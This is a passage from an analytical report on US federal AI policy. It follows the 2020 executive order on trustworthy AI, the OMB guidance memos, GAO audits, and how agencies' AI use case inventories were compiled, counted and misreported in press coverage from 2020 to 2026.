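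Engler's judgment that Canada was "further along" and "more formalized" therefore seems right. But the American order was broader. It covered AI already in use, while Canada's assessment, as Nextgov described it, was for new systems. The order also covered AI that makes no decisions about people, such as weather models. One weakness of Canada's method is that a department can offset a serious risk with safeguards against a different one. Friedler and Selbst note that the only solid barrier to using a system is who must sign off on it.

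### Could OMB write useful guidance?

Engler doubted that OMB would have the resources to turn the principles into rules. He told Nextgov that because government AI is so varied, it would take great effort to write guidance "general enough to apply to every application" and still specific enough to mean much.

GAO found in 2023 that OMB had not posted the roadmap. OMB responded that Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set its own tasks and deadlines for OMB, had superseded the requirement. The roadmap was already more than two years overdue when Biden issued that order in October 2023. GAO accepted OMB's explanation in July 2024 and marked its recommendation as implemented.

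OMB issued the guidance, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024. It singled out AI uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety rather than trying to classify every application. It listed examples that agencies should presume were in that group and set minimum safeguards for all such uses. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waiver.

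In the second Trump administration, OMB replaced the Biden-era memo M-24-10 with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. Friedler and Selbst compared the two memos and found more continuity than they had expected.

| | M-24-10 (Biden, 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses needing safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | A single "high-impact" group, covering much the same uses |
| Before use | Real-world testing and an impact assessment | The same, in less detail |
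| During use | Monitoring and staff training | The same |
| Discrimination | Reduce harmful bias, even where it is legal | Look for effects that may break civil-rights or privacy laws |
| People harmed by a decision | Notice, a way to appeal to a person, and an opt-out | A way to appeal, but no required notice or opt-out |
| Safeguards not met | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |
| Length | 34 pages | 25 pages |

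Under either memo, the benefits software would probably need testing and an assessment before the agency could use it. Those requirements are far more specific than the nine principles. Engler was right about the delay but too pessimistic about what OMB could eventually produce.

He was right about resources in another way. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB's one technical office could never have overseen thousands of uses, so OMB prescribed procedures it could check and left judgments about each system to the agencies. An agency can follow every step and still end up with a poor system. In March 2026, ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* reported that GAO had found OMB's guidance did not fully address AI's privacy risks.

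The 2020 order had little influence on the safeguards. Friedler and Selbst trace them mainly to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House paper on protecting the public from AI's harms. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has a stake in that account. But some sentences in the two documents are nearly identical, which is hard to explain otherwise.

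### Could the order survive?

Nextgov noted that a later president could reverse the order. Engler thought a White House facing a pandemic and an economic crisis might give the order little attention, but that it might continue because it "doesn't seem super objectionable".

Both predictions came true. Judging by the missing roadmap, the order received little attention, but Biden never rescinded it, and agencies did some of the work. The Treasury, for example, published a compliance plan in December 2022.

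That month Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which made the inventories a legal requirement. Friedler and Selbst write that the law "hardened" the order, but this is truer of the inventories than of the principles. In the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that carries federal law, OMB only has to "consider" the principles when it writes guidance, alongside recommendations from the National Security Commission and advice from other agencies. A president could now revoke the order without ending the inventories, but the law protects the principles much less.

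Trump revoked Biden's AI order at the start of his second term. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) describes that order's safeguards for privacy, civil rights and equity. Trump's own 2020 order did not mention equity, which probably made it easier to keep. Some of the staff were also the same, including Parker, who stayed at OSTP for a time under Biden and returned as its principal deputy director under Trump.

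In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which explicitly builds on the 2020 order. It adds the principles that the large language models agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. The 2020 order called for accurate and lawful AI, but not for any particular stance on political questions.

Nextgov/FCW's report on the new policies, which its sister title Government Executive (2025) carried, was more skeptical than Nextgov's 2020 analysis. Experts questioned how the government would carry out the ban on "woke" AI and how it would affect free speech. A former senior AI official at a federal agency, who asked for anonymity for fear of retribution, saw "inherent contradictions" in the AI Action Plan released alongside the order. GAO's 2025 list of federal AI requirements includes both the 2020 order and the new one.

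## The first inventories of government AI uses and what became of them

In Nextgov's December 2020 analysis of the order on trustworthy AI, Larson of Booz Allen called the AI use case inventory "a daunting task" because agencies already ran algorithms in so many places, from back offices to public services. Engler expected agencies to retire few systems. The early inventories show that Larson was right. Engler's forecast is harder to check, partly because the first inventory form had no way to record a retired system.

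Nextgov supported Larson's point with an example from the Energy Department, which had set up an AI and Technology Office in 2019 to coordinate its work. In November 2020, the department's inspector general reported that the office had found almost 300 AI projects but thought they were only about half the total.

### A late start

The CIO Council's instructions for the inventories were due about February 1, 2021, but are dated October 6, 2021. Agencies' deadlines were counted from the instructions, so the later steps also slipped by eight months.

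| Step | Latest date under the order | Latest date after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| CIO Council issues instructions | February 1, 2021 | October 6, 2021 (actual) |
| Agencies finish their first inventories | July 31, 2021 | April 4, 2022 |
| Agencies publish them | November 28, 2021 | August 2, 2022 |

The first inventories appeared in June 2022, 18 months after Trump signed the order.

The instructions required little detail. According to GAO, each entry needed at least a name or other identifying information, a contact, a summary, a stage of development, and whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Agencies listed the stage as "planned" or as in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year.

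OPM, for example, uses AI to suggest vacancies to people on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site. A job seeker could learn from a complete entry that the software existed, what it did and roughly how long OPM had used it. OPM didn't have to say in the entry whether anyone had tested the software, or whether it steered some groups of applicants away from better jobs.

The order excluded research and development from the inventories, which still had to include planned uses. This caused trouble for years because a system that scientists are still building can be both a research project and a planned use.

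### The search for published inventories

Lawrence and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who had looked for the agency AI plans, also looked for the inventories. They searched between late October and mid-November 2022, about three months after the publication deadline, and released their results that December. They counted only what they could verify publicly, and found no inventory for 76 percent of the 220 agencies that the order might have covered.

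That figure probably makes compliance look worse than it was. Many of the 220 were small, and some arguably fell outside the order. A small agency with no AI would have had nothing to list, and from outside it would have looked the same as one that had ignored the order. (OMB has since dealt with this problem. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency that uses no AI must post a notice on its website.)

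The researchers' narrower test avoids most of these problems. They looked at 23 large agencies with known uses of AI and found no inventory at 11 of them (48 percent), so neither small size nor a lack of AI can explain the missing inventories.

Some of the 11 may have compiled an inventory and sent it to OMB without posting it publicly. GAO later found that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed, a different group of 23, had sent inventories to OMB.

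A published inventory could also omit important uses. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition it uses to check travelers' identities. Its parent department, Homeland Security, reported a backpack unit that uses cameras and radar to spot activity at the border, according to GAO. Facial recognition at airports affects far more people than the backpack unit does.

### What GAO found in the entries

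GAO's audit ran from April 2022 to December 2023 and covered the largest civilian agencies. Unlike the Stanford team, GAO could see what agencies had submitted to OMB as well as what they had published. It compared the entries with the CIO Council's instructions, tested them for gaps and duplicates, and asked officials to explain the errors.

The 20 agencies with inventories reported 1,241 uses. NASA and the Commerce Department reported more than half of them, and about half of all the uses were scientific, such as counting seabirds in drone photographs.

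| Stage | Uses |
|---|---|
| Planned | 516 |
| In production | 228 |
| Not given | 346 |
| An answer that wasn't on the form | 151 |

Less than a fifth of the uses were clearly in production. For two fifths, the agency left the stage blank or wrote an answer that wasn't among the form's choices. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) entered "FDA approved" as the stage of one use because, its officials said, none of the choices fit and the form had no "other" option.

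GAO found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories. Nine agencies had wrongly included a total of 277 research projects, more than a fifth of all the entries. The State Department later removed 15 uses because they weren't AI. When GAO followed up during 2024, it had not closed any of its 15 recommendations to correct the inventories.

The other five inventories were complete in the sense that the agencies had filled in every required field, but GAO's method could not detect uses that agencies had left out. Together the five listed only 19 uses, four of them from the Justice Department. Two years later Justice reported 240 uses, including 124 that it considered capable of affecting people's rights or safety. Some of the 240 were probably new, but it is hard to believe that a department that includes the FBI had only four uses of AI in 2022.

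Energy listed 117 uses, about a fifth as many as the roughly 600 projects that the inspector general's figures imply. The counts differ in scope because the order excluded research and the inspector general included recently completed projects. Nobody has published a list that would let outsiders match the projects to the inventory entries, so it's uncertain whether the exclusion explains the whole gap. GAO also found missing information and duplicates in Energy's inventory. It counted none of the 117 uses as public, but it counted only those the agency had explicitly marked as releasable.

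### Who covered the inventories

Searches turned up no Nextgov or FCW stories from 2021 to 2023 on the inventories, although either outlet may have published some. FedScoop did much of the reporting that is easy to find now. More than two years after the order, it reported that developing the inventories "hasn't gone smoothly". Christie Lawrence, the lead author of the Stanford study, told FedScoop that the 2020 order requiring the inventories carried the force of law, unlike voluntary documents such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

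When GAO's audit came out in December 2023, FedScoop noted that the findings echoed the Stanford research and its own earlier reporting. In 2025, under the second Trump administration, FedScoop obtained internal instructions that set a December 2 deadline for agencies to post their inventories. The administration moved the deadline to January 28, 2026, because of the 43-day government shutdown.

### How much did AI use grow in 2025?

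Nextgov/FCW reported on the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026, and its sister publication Government Executive ran the story as *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The story listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before, and attributed the increase to the government's "continued appetite" for advanced AI.

The 1,757 figure is out of date. It matches OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as of December 17, 2024, when 37 agencies had reported. In January 2025, Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, cited the same number of agencies and "more than 1,700" uses in *AI in Action* (2025). OMB kept adding late submissions, and by January 23, 2025, its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

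The first version omitted the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration, whose 376 uses account for the whole difference between the two versions. Nextgov/FCW therefore compared a 2025 total that included the Justice Department with a 2024 total that didn't. The increase from the revised 2024 total is 69 percent.

The trade site ExecutiveGov repeated the mistake. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) summarized the Nextgov/FCW story and repeated that the total had more than doubled, two paragraphs before giving the revised figure of 2,133.

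The number of agencies is also uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41 agencies with uses in the 2025 inventory, not 56. The other 15 may have told OMB they had no AI or only common commercial tools, but neither source explains the gap. Using 41 instead of 56 makes a large difference to the average.

| Inventory | Uses | Agencies | Uses per agency |
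|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, December version | 1,757 | 37 | 47 |
| 2024, revised | 2,133 | 41 | 52 |
| 2025, as Nextgov/FCW reported it | 3,611 | 56 | 64 |
| 2025, with Brookings' count of agencies | 3,611 | 41 | 88 |

In Nextgov/FCW's figures, much of the growth seems to come from additional agencies, since uses per agency rose by only about a third. In the revised figures, the number of agencies didn't change. The revised comparison is better because it leaves out agencies that apparently had nothing to report. New agencies could not have added many uses anyway, since the 11 small agencies in the 2025 inventory had 60 in total, according to Brookings.

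The larger distortion comes from agencies that changed what they reported. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. GAO's figures for fiscal 2022 are further evidence against reading the jump as growth.

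| Agency | Fiscal 2022 | 2024, revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy | 117 | 79 | 340 |
| Health and Human Services | 87 | 271 | 447 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| Justice | 4 | 240 | 314 |

NASA was roughly back where it started. Energy's total has moved around for similar reasons. It rose in 2023, when the department attributed the increase to a clearer definition of research, then fell in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. (The 2022 figures include uses that agencies reported only to OMB, so they aren't strictly comparable with the later public ones.)

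Nextgov/FCW reported that the Department of Health and Human Services "drove the growth" in both years. The department had the most uses in 2025, but it added 176 that year, fewer than NASA (407) or Energy (261). The story also described the department's 447 uses as "active", but the inventory includes projects that are still in development or have been abandoned. Of the uses across the government whose stage Brookings could find, nearly 60 percent were pilots or not yet deployed.

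Even without NASA, the total rose by about 51 percent. GAO had earlier found that reported uses at the same 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The 2025 rules held the count down in one respect by letting agencies report 20 common kinds of AI collectively, including software that drafts documents, writes code or summarizes meetings. A department where thousands of employees use a chatbot to write first drafts might list that once or not count it as an individual use at all.

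When FedScoop asked whether the increase came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, said, "It's probably both and also NASA."

Nextgov/FCW's story was more useful on suppliers. It found that 102 uses relied on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. It also reported that the Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. As in 2020, however, the outlet did not mention that agencies have to publish their inventories. It named OMB as the only office they had to report to.

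### Did agencies retire any AI?

The 2020 order required agencies to plan how they would fix or retire noncompliant AI applications. In 2023, GAO found that ten of the agencies it reviewed still needed to produce, finish or approve their plans. The ten included Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and the Treasury, even though the Treasury had published a compliance plan a year earlier. GAO recommended that each of the ten have a plan that dealt with each AI application. All ten recommendations were still open in mid-2024.

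An agency without a plan might still have switched off a bad system, but the early inventories wouldn't have shown it because their only categories were planned and in production. Later forms added a "retired" category. Health and Human Services marked 16 of its 271 uses as retired in 2024, according to *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*. FedScoop reported that about 325 uses across the government, or about 9 percent, were retired in 2025.

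OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory and that the agency has since stopped developing or using. The agency keeps it in the inventory for one more year and can then remove it. If agencies followed that definition, the 325 retired uses were among the 2,133 reported in 2024, which means about 15 percent of those ended within a year.

The large number of retirements doesn't show that Engler was wrong, because he was talking about systems that agencies would retire in response to the order. OMB's form has no question about why a use ended, so the total combines unsafe systems with failed pilots, expired contracts and software replaced by something better. It would also include uses of Claude that agencies ended because of the dispute with Anthropic. None of the sources identifies a system that an agency retired for breaking the 2020 principles.

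A better test came on April 3, 2026, when M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact AI took effect for any use without a waiver. The 2025 inventory listed 445 high-impact uses. For those already in full operation, agencies had to report on nine additional items, including testing, independent review, staff training and appeals.

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of that information. A missing answer doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing, and an agency that left out one of the nine would count the same as one that left out all of them. Martorana's figures for 2024 look much better, with impact assessments complete for more than 80 percent of the riskier uses. But they measure individual safeguards, and they predate the Justice Department's report of 124 uses, which made up more than a third of the final total for that year.

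Agencies could also avoid the deadline without fixing or retiring anything by deciding that a use wasn't high-impact. The label applies only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas the previous rules required only that AI "significantly influence" the outcome. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. Agencies had decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses of that kind are.

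Brookings tried to measure the relabeling by matching uses across the two years. Of the 207 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they labeled 175 high-impact in 2025. The 32 that they didn't included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also labeled eight uses high-impact in 2025 that they hadn't classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024.

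Most of the labels therefore survived, which suggests that agencies did not reclassify their AI wholesale. But the matching depends on names staying the same, because some agencies don't keep the identification numbers that OMB requires. It also can't cover systems that were new in 2025. Wirtschafter called the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI plays a part in a decision than whether it is the principal basis, since a person usually makes the final choice after seeing the software's output.

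Friedler was also disappointed by the VA, which has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. In 2024 the VA explained how it managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but its 2025 inventory omits much of that detail. She accepted that the VA might still be taking the same care, but had "a lot less confidence" that it was.
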